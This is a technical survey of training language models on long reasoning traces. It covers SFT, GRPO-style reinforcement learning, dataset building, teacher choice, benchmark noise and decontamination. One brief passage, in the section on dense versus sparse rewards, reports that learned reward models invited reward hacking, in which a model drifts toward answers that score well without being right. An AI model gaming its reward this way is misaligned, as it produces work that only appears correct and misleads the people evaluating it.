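# Long chain-of-thought datasets as training signal: supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with denser rewards

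## Background: reasoning traces, two ways of training on them, and what makes a reward dense

A long chain-of-thought dataset is a collection of problems, most often in mathematics, science or programming, with full written solutions that can run to thousands of words and include false starts, checks and corrections. Developers use these datasets in two ways to train language models to reason. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the written reasoning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with the written reasoning used to build the reward. The usual reward in RL for reasoning depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Written reasoning makes it possible to use a denser reward that scores individual steps or even individual words. Most of the controlled evidence on how well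 this works comes from small models with public weights and competition mathematics.

### Tokens and traces

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words; 10,000 tokens of English are roughly 7,500 words. Given any text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the response ends. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Papers on RL call the model a policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters.

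A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong et al., 2025) calls a trace "long" only if it is longer than usual and the model also branches into alternative approaches, backtracks from those that fail, and detects and corrects mistakes in its intermediate steps.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) includes an example trace from a model built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. The model squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, stops with "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation. According to *AIME*, a results page from the benchmarking company Vals AI, DeepSeek-R1 used about 10,000 tokens per question on a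 hard high-school mathematics exam, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write long traces, used about 1,300.

### Imitating the trace

The model under training is the student, and the model that supplies traces or scores is the teacher. In SFT the developer takes a problem $x$ and a response $y$ from the dataset and adjusts the student to make $y$ more probable. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, treat the response as a long rationale followed by a final answer. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is for one example

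$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the dataset's response, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the student gives to that token after the problem and the preceding text. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign turns the sum into a penalty. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training averages the loss over many examples and adjusts the parameters to lower it, with a stronger push towards tokens the student was less likely to write.

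A 10,000-token trace therefore supplies 10,000 targets. The final answer may occupy only ten of them, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the reasoning. The formula also gives each token in a dead end the same weight as each token in the step that solves the problem.

When the traces come from a teacher model, SFT is a form of distillation, in which a student is trained to match a teacher's output probabilities. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains the link. Full distillation compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. An estimate that takes less computation uses only the token the teacher wrote, subtracting the student's log-probability for that token from the teacher's. The teacher's term does not depend on the student's parameters, so it drops out of the optimisation, leaving the SFT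 loss. Each token in a trace is thus a single sample from the teacher's output probabilities at that position.

### Rewarding the answer

Outcome-reward RL needs only problems whose answers a program can check, so the dataset doesn't have to include written reasoning. Papers usually call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The student writes a complete response, called a rollout, and the program compares its final answer with the reference answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

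A raw reward of 1 carries little information until one knows how hard the problem is for this student. RL methods therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a rollout did than some baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed, does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem and compares them with one another:

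$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the student makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Other counts out of 8 work out as follows.

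| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

A rare success counts for much more than a common one. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes this as a bias with trade-offs, since dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on problems where the attempts are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

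When all 8 attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is exactly 0. Apart from any separate penalty term, the problem then contributes nothing to the student's training, however much computing the attempts used. The same happens when all 8 attempts succeed. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a training setup that discards rollouts with zero advantage and waits for enough samples with a nonzero advantage before each update. All-fail groups are common on hard problems; a student with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 8 about 92% of the time.

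Under outcome supervision, GRPO updates every token in a rollout with the same advantage, as *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In the 2-out-of-8 case, every token of a correct rollout gets +1.73, including tokens from a wrong approach that the model later abandoned. Every token of a wrong rollout gets −0.58, even if the derivation is sound except for one arithmetic slip near the end.

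The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. GRPO limits the size of this change in two ways. Clipping limits the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the student wrote the rollout. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the student close to a reference copy of itself. In the main DeepSeek experiment, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems per update, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout at first and 65,536 later. They also rewarded the student for putting its reasoning inside the required tags, so the reward did not depend only on correctness.

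### On-policy and off-policy, dense and sparse

SFT and outcome-reward RL differ in where the training text comes from and how often the student receives feedback within it. Training is on-policy if the student samples the text and off-policy if the text comes from another source. A reward is dense if it arrives at many points in a rollout, per step or per token, and sparse if it arrives once. Researchers class SFT as dense because it supplies a target at every token, although it has no reward in the strict sense.

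*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, arranges the methods along these lines. The columns on who writes the text and who scores it show what each label involves.

| Method | Who writes the text | What scores it | Policy | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A teacher or other outside source | Each token of the given response is a target | Off-policy | Dense |
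| Outcome-reward RL | The student | One check of the final answer | On-policy | Sparse |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probability for each token | On-policy | Dense |

The post explains the difference through chess. Outcome-reward RL is like playing games without a coach and being told only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions a novice seldom reaches. This weakness shows up in long responses, because in SFT the student always predicts the next token after text the teacher wrote, while in use it continues its own text. An early mistake that the teacher would never have made then leads to contexts the training data did not cover.

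On-policy distillation is like a coach grading each of a novice's own moves. The student writes the rollout, and the teacher scores each token by the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's token probabilities stray from the teacher's, averaged over text the student writes. A process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a reasoning trace, also gives a dense reward on the student's own text, but it gives one score per step and doesn't compare token probabilities.

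A denser reward can still be worse. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models in DeepSeek's reasoning training, whether they scored answers or steps, because they had found such models open to reward hacking in large-scale RL. In reward hacking, the student drifts towards text that scores well without being right. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit in this way.

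### From human rationales to copied traces

The first datasets of written reasoning were short and human-made. GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, paired grade-school word problems with a few lines of working. In 2022 researchers found that large models reasoned better when a prompt showed or requested intermediate steps. Yu and colleagues recount that the field then moved to fine-tuning on traces, often written by stronger models, because prompting affects a model only while it is in use and gives unstable results. In 2023 OpenAI released data in which human labellers had marked the individual steps of model-written solutions as right, wrong or neutral. All of these approaches depended on human labour at some point, and Guo and colleagues object that human-annotated reasoning is slow to scale, carries human biases, and caps a model's performance at the level of its examples.

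On September 12, 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a model that had learned through RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI showed users only a model-written summary of the traces, so nobody outside the company could build a dataset from the raw ones. The company wanted to monitor unaltered reasoning without showing it to the public, and it also listed "competitive advantage" among its considerations. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took that phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other models trained on its reasoning.

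DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with visible reasoning traces and downloadable weights. It had trained an experimental companion model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model without fine-tuning on traces, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1's own training alternated between fine-tuning and RL. DeepSeek also released several smaller models distilled from R1, which showed that small models could learn to reason this way from a larger model's text. Anyone with a set of problems could now collect R1's reasoning in bulk, although R1 was not the first source of open long traces. Alibaba's Qwen team had released QwQ-32B-Preview a few months earlier, and Yeo and colleagues used it as their teacher.

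### The tests

Most comparisons of training recipes report scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). There are two exams a year, each with 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A year's AIME therefore has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Scores are usually pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

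With only 30 problems, a model that gets about half of them right in a single run has a standard error of around 9 points, if the problems are treated as a random draw from a larger pool. Averaging over repeated runs, as Vals AI does with 8 per exam, reduces the variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Yeo and colleagues compared two sources of traces for an 8-billion-parameter student. After RL, the student scored 4.0% on AIME 2024 with one source and 2.7% with the other. The first score is nearly 50% higher in relative terms, but the difference is less than half of one problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 somewhat easier competition problems, the same comparison gave 59.4% and 52.4%, a difference of 35 problems, which is far better evidence.

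*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly held competitions, also found signs that most leading models had seen AIME 2024 problems in training. To guard against this, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new contest problems and tags each with its release date, so testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data (LLM Stats, *LiveCodeBench v6*). GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Its "diamond" subset, the one most papers report, has 198 multiple-choice questions that expert validators answered correctly but at most one of three non-experts got right.

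All of these tests are now too easy for frontier models. Vals AI has archived its AIME page with a top score of 98.13%, and its *GPQA Diamond* and *LiveCodeBench* pages ended with top scores of 95.45% and 90.52%. More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. Researchers still use the tests above to compare training recipes on small open models, which score low enough for differences to show. If a 7-billion-parameter student improves from 30% to 40% on AIME, that is evidence about the recipe but little evidence of what the best current systems can do.

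## Building the dataset: questions, teachers, sampling and filtering

Developers collect traces by sending questions to a teacher model and saving what it writes. It is harder to decide which questions to send, how many answers to collect for each, and what to throw away. Testing any of these choices properly requires a new set of traces and a new training run, so many developers have relied on intuition. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, ran more than 1,000 such tests while building the OpenThoughts3 dataset.

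In each test, the team changed one step of the pipeline, generated 31,600 examples and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. That sample size, halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, was large enough to show differences and small enough to make repeated tests practical. They averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, including AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. They kept the best option at each step before moving to the next, and used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher until the last step. They held back four more benchmarks, including AIME 2025, until the recipe was final.

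A 1-point difference in these tests may be noise, though a 5-point difference is meaningful. The standard errors, usually 0.3 to 0.6 points on the overall average, come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't capture the variation that Guha and colleagues note between training runs on the same data. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to overestimate the winner's performance.

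### Finding and mixing questions

People write questions for contests, exams and online forums. A language model can also invent questions or extract them from existing text such as a textbook. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of code questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. The choice of source had a large effect. Across the code sources, the overall average score ranged from 21.6 to 38.8. Whether a person or a language model wrote the questions mattered much less. On the mathematics benchmarks, the model-written OpenMath-2-Math gave 58.8 and the human-written NuminaMath gave 58.5, while the weakest source gave 38.6.

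The next test mixed the best sources in each subject, keeping the total at 31,600. For code, the overall averages were as follows.

| Code sources mixed | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Best 1 | 39.9 |
| Best 2 | 41.3 |
| Best 4 | 38.6 |
| Best 8 | 37.0 |
| Best 16 | 36.4 |

Two sources beat sixteen by about 5 points, and one or two sources also worked best in mathematics and science. The team added sources in order of rank, so each addition was weaker than the ones already in the mix. The extra variety did not make up for this drop in quality, but the test does not show that variety itself is harmful.

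Adding a source can help when it covers something the dataset lacks. For *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for models that read images as well as text. Their general visual questions included little mathematics. Adding two mathematics datasets raised the average on three visual-mathematics benchmarks from 55.2 to 56.3, though it also made the dataset larger.

Guha and colleagues found a problem with their own method of choosing each subject's data by an average over all subjects. Training on code alone can improve science scores; for example, one of their code datasets gave 47.3% on GPQA Diamond and another gave 36.7%. That gap disappeared when the team added the same science data to each, with both mixtures scoring 52.7%, so it was a poor reason to prefer the first dataset.

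### Picking the hard questions

A source can hold millions of questions, far more than it is practical to have a teacher answer. Two filters worked best for OpenThoughts3. One keeps the questions that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates hardest. The other has a model answer every question briefly and keeps those with the longest responses. Compared with random choice, the best filter added about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code. Older filters, which sort text with a simple trained classifier or by its similarity to chosen examples, did worse.

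A small model can apparently judge the difficulty of questions well enough to filter them. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of mathematics problems from 1 to 10 and then checked DeepSeek-R1's answers. R1 got more than 75% right at the lowest rating and less than 57% at the highest.

Two small datasets from early 2025 selected questions much more strictly. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including 182 from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability. They removed questions with failed requests or formatting problems, which left 51,581. They then removed every question that either of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could solve, which left 24,496. To cover a range of subjects, they repeatedly picked a field at random and then a question from that field, favouring questions with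 long traces. They also took 384 questions directly from datasets they trusted. The result, s1K, has 1,000 questions from 50 fields.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) began with tens of millions of mathematics problems. It discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within a few attempts, and then those that R1 and other strong reasoning models solved too often. Balancing the remaining problems by topic left 817.

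To test whether difficulty was responsible for the gain, Ye and colleagues built three sets of 500 problems, from easy textbook-style questions to past AIME problems, and had R1 answer them. Training on the hardest set gave accuracy on AIME 2024 that was 16 points higher than training on the easiest. But past AIME problems closely resemble the test. Harder problems also produce longer traces, so the comparison can't separate difficulty from length. A survey by Yu and colleagues cites a study which found that length matters more. Length alone is not enough, though, since when Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student on the 1,000 questions with the longest traces, it scored 90.4% on MATH-500, compared with 93.0% after training on s1K.

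In OpenMMReasoner, filtering for difficulty lowered the average from 55.2 to 51.3. This is compatible with the OpenThoughts result, because the OpenThoughts filter chose from a large pool and always ended with 31,600 examples, so it replaced easy questions with hard ones. OpenMMReasoner filtered a dataset that had already been built, so filtering made it smaller.

### Several answers to one question

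A teacher model writes a different trace each time it answers the same question, so a developer can enlarge a dataset without finding new questions. Guha and colleagues tried 1, 4 and 16 answers per question, combined with three ways of handling duplicate questions: keeping them all, removing exact copies, or also removing near-copies. Every dataset had 31,600 examples, so those with 16 answers per question contained only about 1,975 questions.

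That loss of variety barely lowered scores. In science, all nine combinations scored between 34.2 and 36.2, and the top two used 16 answers per question. In mathematics, 4 answers per question scored highest, followed by 16. No method of removing duplicates stood out. The team chose 16 answers everywhere because that lets a good source, which is hard to replace, grow at least sixteenfold.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of answers per question. They sampled 1, 2, 4 or 8 from Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, a large Alibaba model that reads images, and kept only those that passed a correctness check. The average scores were 50.5, 52.7, 52.9 and 55.2, respectively. The dataset also grew from about 59,000 examples to 583,000, so the 4.7-point gain reflects both more varied answers and more training data. The OpenThoughts test, which held the dataset size fixed, suggests that much of the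 gain came from the additional data.

### Which answers to keep

OpenThoughts3 keeps its teacher's wrong answers, though most people would expect removing them to improve a dataset. To test filters on datasets of equal size, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. The results for mathematics data follow.

| Answer filter | Examples | Overall average | Mathematics average |
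|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Remove non-English answers | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Keep answers a GPT model judges correct | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| Remove long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0 | 64.5 |

The filtered sets should be compared with the random half, since the unfiltered set had twice as much data. Even on that comparison, no filter won, and checking for correctness lowered the overall score by 1.6 points. Filtering did slightly better in the other subjects. The best filter for code was a classifier trained to prefer R1's answers to GPT-4o-mini's, and the best for science kept the longest answers, but neither clearly beat training on everything. A developer who has already paid for the traces will therefore rarely benefit from discarding half of them.

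s1K points the same way. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of its answers correct. Muennighoff and colleagues left the wrong ones in because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, and it still improved a great deal. Yu and colleagues cite later work in which training on incorrect traces improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. They also cite a study in which final-answer correctness was not enough as a filter, and choosing traces whose steps were relevant and followed from one another gave better results.

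Unreliable checks may be part of the problem, since a faulty test can reject a correct program. When Guha and colleagues filtered code with tests written by GPT-4o-mini, the student scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, against 38.5% with a random sample of the same size. Automatic checks also handle proofs poorly, but removing proof questions from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset for that reason lowered the average score from 41.9 to 39.4.

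This result may depend on the size of the student. The earlier dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, used verification, so the team trained models on it with and without that step. Verification lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised the 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1 to 64.5. This is only one comparison at each size, but the gaps are larger than those in the main test and run in opposite directions, so filtering may still help when training a larger model.

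The finding also covers only SFT, with strong teachers and questions that had already been selected. Guha and colleagues did not study datasets for RL, so the finding is not evidence about the reference answers used to compute rewards in outcome-reward RL, where a wrong answer penalises correct rollouts.

Filtering matters most when the student learns from its own samples, a method called rejection sampling or self-distillation. The developer samples several answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on those. Here the filter provides all of the signal. If a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own text, the average push on its parameters is zero:

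$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely. Averaged over all the responses the model might write, these updates cancel out, so training on its own responses moves the model in a consistent direction only if some are discarded. A stronger teacher's text differs from what the student would write, so the student can learn from it even without filtering.

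Self-generated data stays close to the student's usual style, but it contains no correct solutions to problems the student never solves. Yu and colleagues describe methods that produce these solutions by showing the student the reference answer and asking it to correct its failed attempt.

In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to showing the teacher the reference answer, and they withhold it. A model that knows the answer may write a fluent justification without having worked it out, and the student then learns to justify answers rather than find them. Their dataset trains models to apply new information from long documents, such as an appliance manual or an invented set of rules. The teacher must first extract the relevant passages and then reason from them. A separate model checks the result against a hidden list of criteria, about seven per question. If the trace fails,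 the teacher sees one criterion it missed and tries again.

Jin and colleagues then choose one trace per question for how well it suits the student. They split each trace into steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and measure how hard each step is for the student to predict:

$$d_j = -\frac{1}{|s_j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_j|} \log p\left(s_{j,t} \mid c, q, s_{<j}, s_{j,<t}\right)$$

This is the SFT loss averaged over the $|s_j|$ tokens of step $j$, with $c$ the document, $q$ the question and $p$ the student's probability. One score is the negative variance of $d_1, \dots, d_n$, which penalises sudden jumps in difficulty. The other measures how much the trace helps the student predict the reference answer $a$:

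$$S_\Delta = \text{PPL}(a \mid c, q) - \text{PPL}(a \mid c, q, y)$$

PPL is perplexity, which is low when the student assigns the text high probability, and $y$ is the trace. The method rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 across the candidates for each question, then takes their weighted average. A trace whose steps are all equally hard gets as good a variance score as one whose steps are all equally easy.

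The pipeline began with 25,060 traces. Length checks left 24,163, the hidden criteria left 21,297, and the final selection left 4,179. About four in five of the discarded traces had passed every check. Jin and colleagues report that student models trained on the resulting set beat strong baselines on long-document tasks. Discarding traces that passed every check is the opposite of the OpenThoughts policy of keeping all 16 answers, and the two approaches haven't been compared on the same task.

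### Choosing a teacher

The strongest model available is not necessarily the best teacher. Guha and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Training on QwQ's traces instead of R1's raised the student's average score from 42.3 to 44.2 for code data and from 41.6 to 44.2 for mathematics data, so they used QwQ for the final dataset.

QwQ was the better teacher for mathematics data, although they describe it as the weaker model. Their own measurements make this less surprising, since QwQ scored slightly higher than R1 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. R1 was far ahead on science, with 73.7% against 65.0% on GPQA Diamond, and averaged 65.3 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 64.2 for QwQ.

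The s1K dataset gives a clearer example of a stronger teacher producing a weaker student. Three teachers answered the same 1,000 questions, and the students trained on their answers scored 63.6% on GPQA Diamond with R1's traces, 59.6% with those of Google's Gemini and 51.5% with those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Claude 3.7 itself scored about 76%, slightly above R1. One proposed reason is that some styles of reasoning are easier for a student to imitate. A stronger teacher can still be better. In OpenMMReasoner, the larger of two candidate teachers gave only slightly better results, 50.5 against 49.8.

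Developers can only use teachers whose reasoning they can see, such as the open-weight models R1 and QwQ. Several closed models, like o1, show only a summary of their reasoning, and their providers' terms restrict using the output to train other models. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues could collect full traces through Google's Gemini interface, but they used R1 to make s1K-1.1, the improved version of their dataset.

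A summary is probably a poor substitute for the full trace. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples and removed the passages where the teacher questioned and rechecked its own work. The average trace length fell from about 11,600 tokens to 328, and the student's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3. A well-written summary would keep more of the argument than this crude cut, but would still leave out most of the false starts and checks.

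The datasets discussed here made quite different choices.

| Dataset | Year | Examples | Source of traces | Answers per question | Check on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 2025 | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1 | None for correctness |
| LIMO | 2025 | 817 | People, R1 and other models | 1 | Correctness, then quality of writing |
| OpenThoughts3 | 2025 | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | 16 | None |
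| OpenMMReasoner | 2025 | 874,000 | Mostly Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | Up to 8 | Correctness |
| Context-CoT | 2026 | 4,179 | Several strong models | 1 | Hidden criteria, then fit to the student |

### Removing the test questions

Public collections of competition problems often contain problems that researchers also use as tests, so developers search their data for overlaps, a step called decontamination.

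Guha and colleagues discard a training example if it meets either of two conditions. One is sharing any run of 13 consecutive tokens with a test question. The other is a similarity of at least 75 on this scale:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{\text{LCS}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It catches a question even though someone has changed a few words or variable names and so broken up the runs of identical tokens.

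The team checked the method on 3,092 copied or altered test questions and 3,000 clean ones. It missed 12 of the copies and wrongly removed 1.4% of the clean questions. The alterations were fairly light, such as synonyms, new variable names and reordered sentences, so a translation or a thorough rewrite could still get through. Muennighoff and colleagues used a stricter rule for overlapping text, removing anything that shared an 8-gram with a test question.

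Decontamination can't remove test questions from the data the student model was trained on before fine-tuning, and that data may include AIME 2024. To limit this risk, Ye and colleagues also tested their model on a 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics competition. Its score rose from 27.3% before fine-tuning to 75.4% after, although none of the 817 training problems was in Chinese. Memorised test questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of LIMO's gain.

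### A million examples or a thousand

After settling every step of the recipe, Guha and colleagues scaled it up to 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The mathematics portion has 16 answers per question, so it uses only about 53,000 questions, chosen from a pool of 3 million. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, is the latest of four that the project trained on successive datasets.

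| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | about 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Both the dataset's size and the recipe used to build it improved results. The last two datasets are nearly the same size, but training on the newer one gave a score almost 15 points higher on AIME 2025, a test the team had not used to make any choices. With the same recipe, increasing the dataset from 100,000 examples to 1.2 million raised the AIME 2025 score from 41.0% to 53.3%. DeepSeek's own distilled 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 38.0%.

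The evidence for small datasets comes from larger student models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reached 50.0% on AIME 2024 after training on s1K and 57.1% after training on LIMO. Muennighoff and colleagues list its score before this training as 26.7%, while Ye and colleagues measured it at 16.5%. This 10-point difference for the same model on the same exam is a reason not to compare scores between papers.

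Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on all 59,000 examples. It scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 3.3 points above the model trained on s1K, but training took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. Because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 13.3 points worse to 20 points better, so the full set may well have a real advantage that this test was too small to detect. Both models scored about 93% on MATH-500, which leaves little room for improvement. The evidence that careful selection beats random choice is somewhat stronger. A model trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for s1K, and 90.6% on MATH-500.

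In a more dramatic comparison, Ye and colleagues found that a model trained on LIMO's 817 examples scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500, while one trained on OpenThoughts-114K scored 50.2% and 80.6%. But Guha and colleagues, who made the larger dataset, got much better results from it. Their 32-billion-parameter model trained on OpenThoughts-114K averaged 83.7 across AIME 2024, MATH-500 and an easier competition, AMC 2023. That is slightly above LIMO's 81.3 and well above the average of about 70 for the OpenThoughts-114K model in LIMO's tests. Differences in training settings may explain some of this gap, and so may the software that extracts the final answer from each response. When Guha and colleagues scored the same model on MATH-500 with two such programs, it got 55.0% with one and 82.2% with the other. The claim that 817 examples beat 114,000 should therefore be treated as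 unproven.

LIMO shows that a few hundred good traces can change a capable model a great deal. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 of their problems into five grades, based on how well organised the solutions were and how often they included checks of earlier steps. Training on the best grade instead of the worst added about 15 points on AIME 2024. The student model's earlier training mattered even more. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat is an older model of the same size, and its original training included less high-quality mathematics and code. After training on the same 817 examples, it reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024, 47 points below the newer model.

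## Fine-tuning on the traces: how much it helps, what is learned and when it fails

SFT pushes hardest on the tokens the student was least likely to write, and the slope of its loss shows by how much. At each position the student computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities $p_v$. If the next token in the trace is $y$, the loss at that position is $-\log p_y$, and its slope with respect to each score is

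$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = y]$ is 1 for the trace's token and 0 for all others. Training moves every score against its slope. The score of $y$ gets an upward push of $1 - p_y$, and each competing token gets a downward push equal to its own probability. If the student already gave $y$ a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01. If it gave $y$ only 0.03, the push is 0.97, about a hundred times as large.

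Even before fine-tuning, a student model assigns high probability to most of the tokens in a trace. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured the loss on each token for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Alibaba model, on traces from DeepSeek-R1. About 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 (a probability above 0.9) before fine-tuning, and about 75% did afterwards. The tokens that stayed hard to predict were mostly words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Now". For a representative set of these words, the average loss fell from 3.54 to 1.53, which means a typical probability rose from about 3% to 22%. Much of the training signal therefore comes from the words that mark turns between steps, and little comes from the routine arithmetic within steps.

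An unlikely token isn't always worth learning, since it may be a slip or an odd choice of words. Yu and colleagues describe methods that reweight the tokens, and these pull in opposite directions. Some train only on the tokens with the highest loss. Another gives token $i$ a weight that shrinks as its loss $\ell_i$ grows:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\ell_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch. The survey's objection applies to both: loss alone can't separate a hard step of reasoning from noise.

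### Errors the teacher never made

Exposure bias is the mismatch that arises because a model trains on a teacher's text but must continue its own text when it generates. It gets worse as the text gets longer.

Suppose the student has a small chance $\epsilon$ at each token of departing from anything the teacher would write, and never recovers once it does. The chance of writing $T$ tokens without departing is $(1-\epsilon)^T$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, that is 99% for a 100-token answer and 37% for a 10,000-token trace. When $\epsilon T$ is small, the expected number of tokens written after a departure is about $\epsilon T^2/2$, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that number.

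This is a worst case, because students recover from some errors. Long traces may help them do so, since they include backtracking. But the traces show the teacher recovering from its own mistakes, and Thinking Machines Lab argues that the student has to learn to recover from the mistakes it makes itself. The post also cites earlier work in which students learned a teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy.

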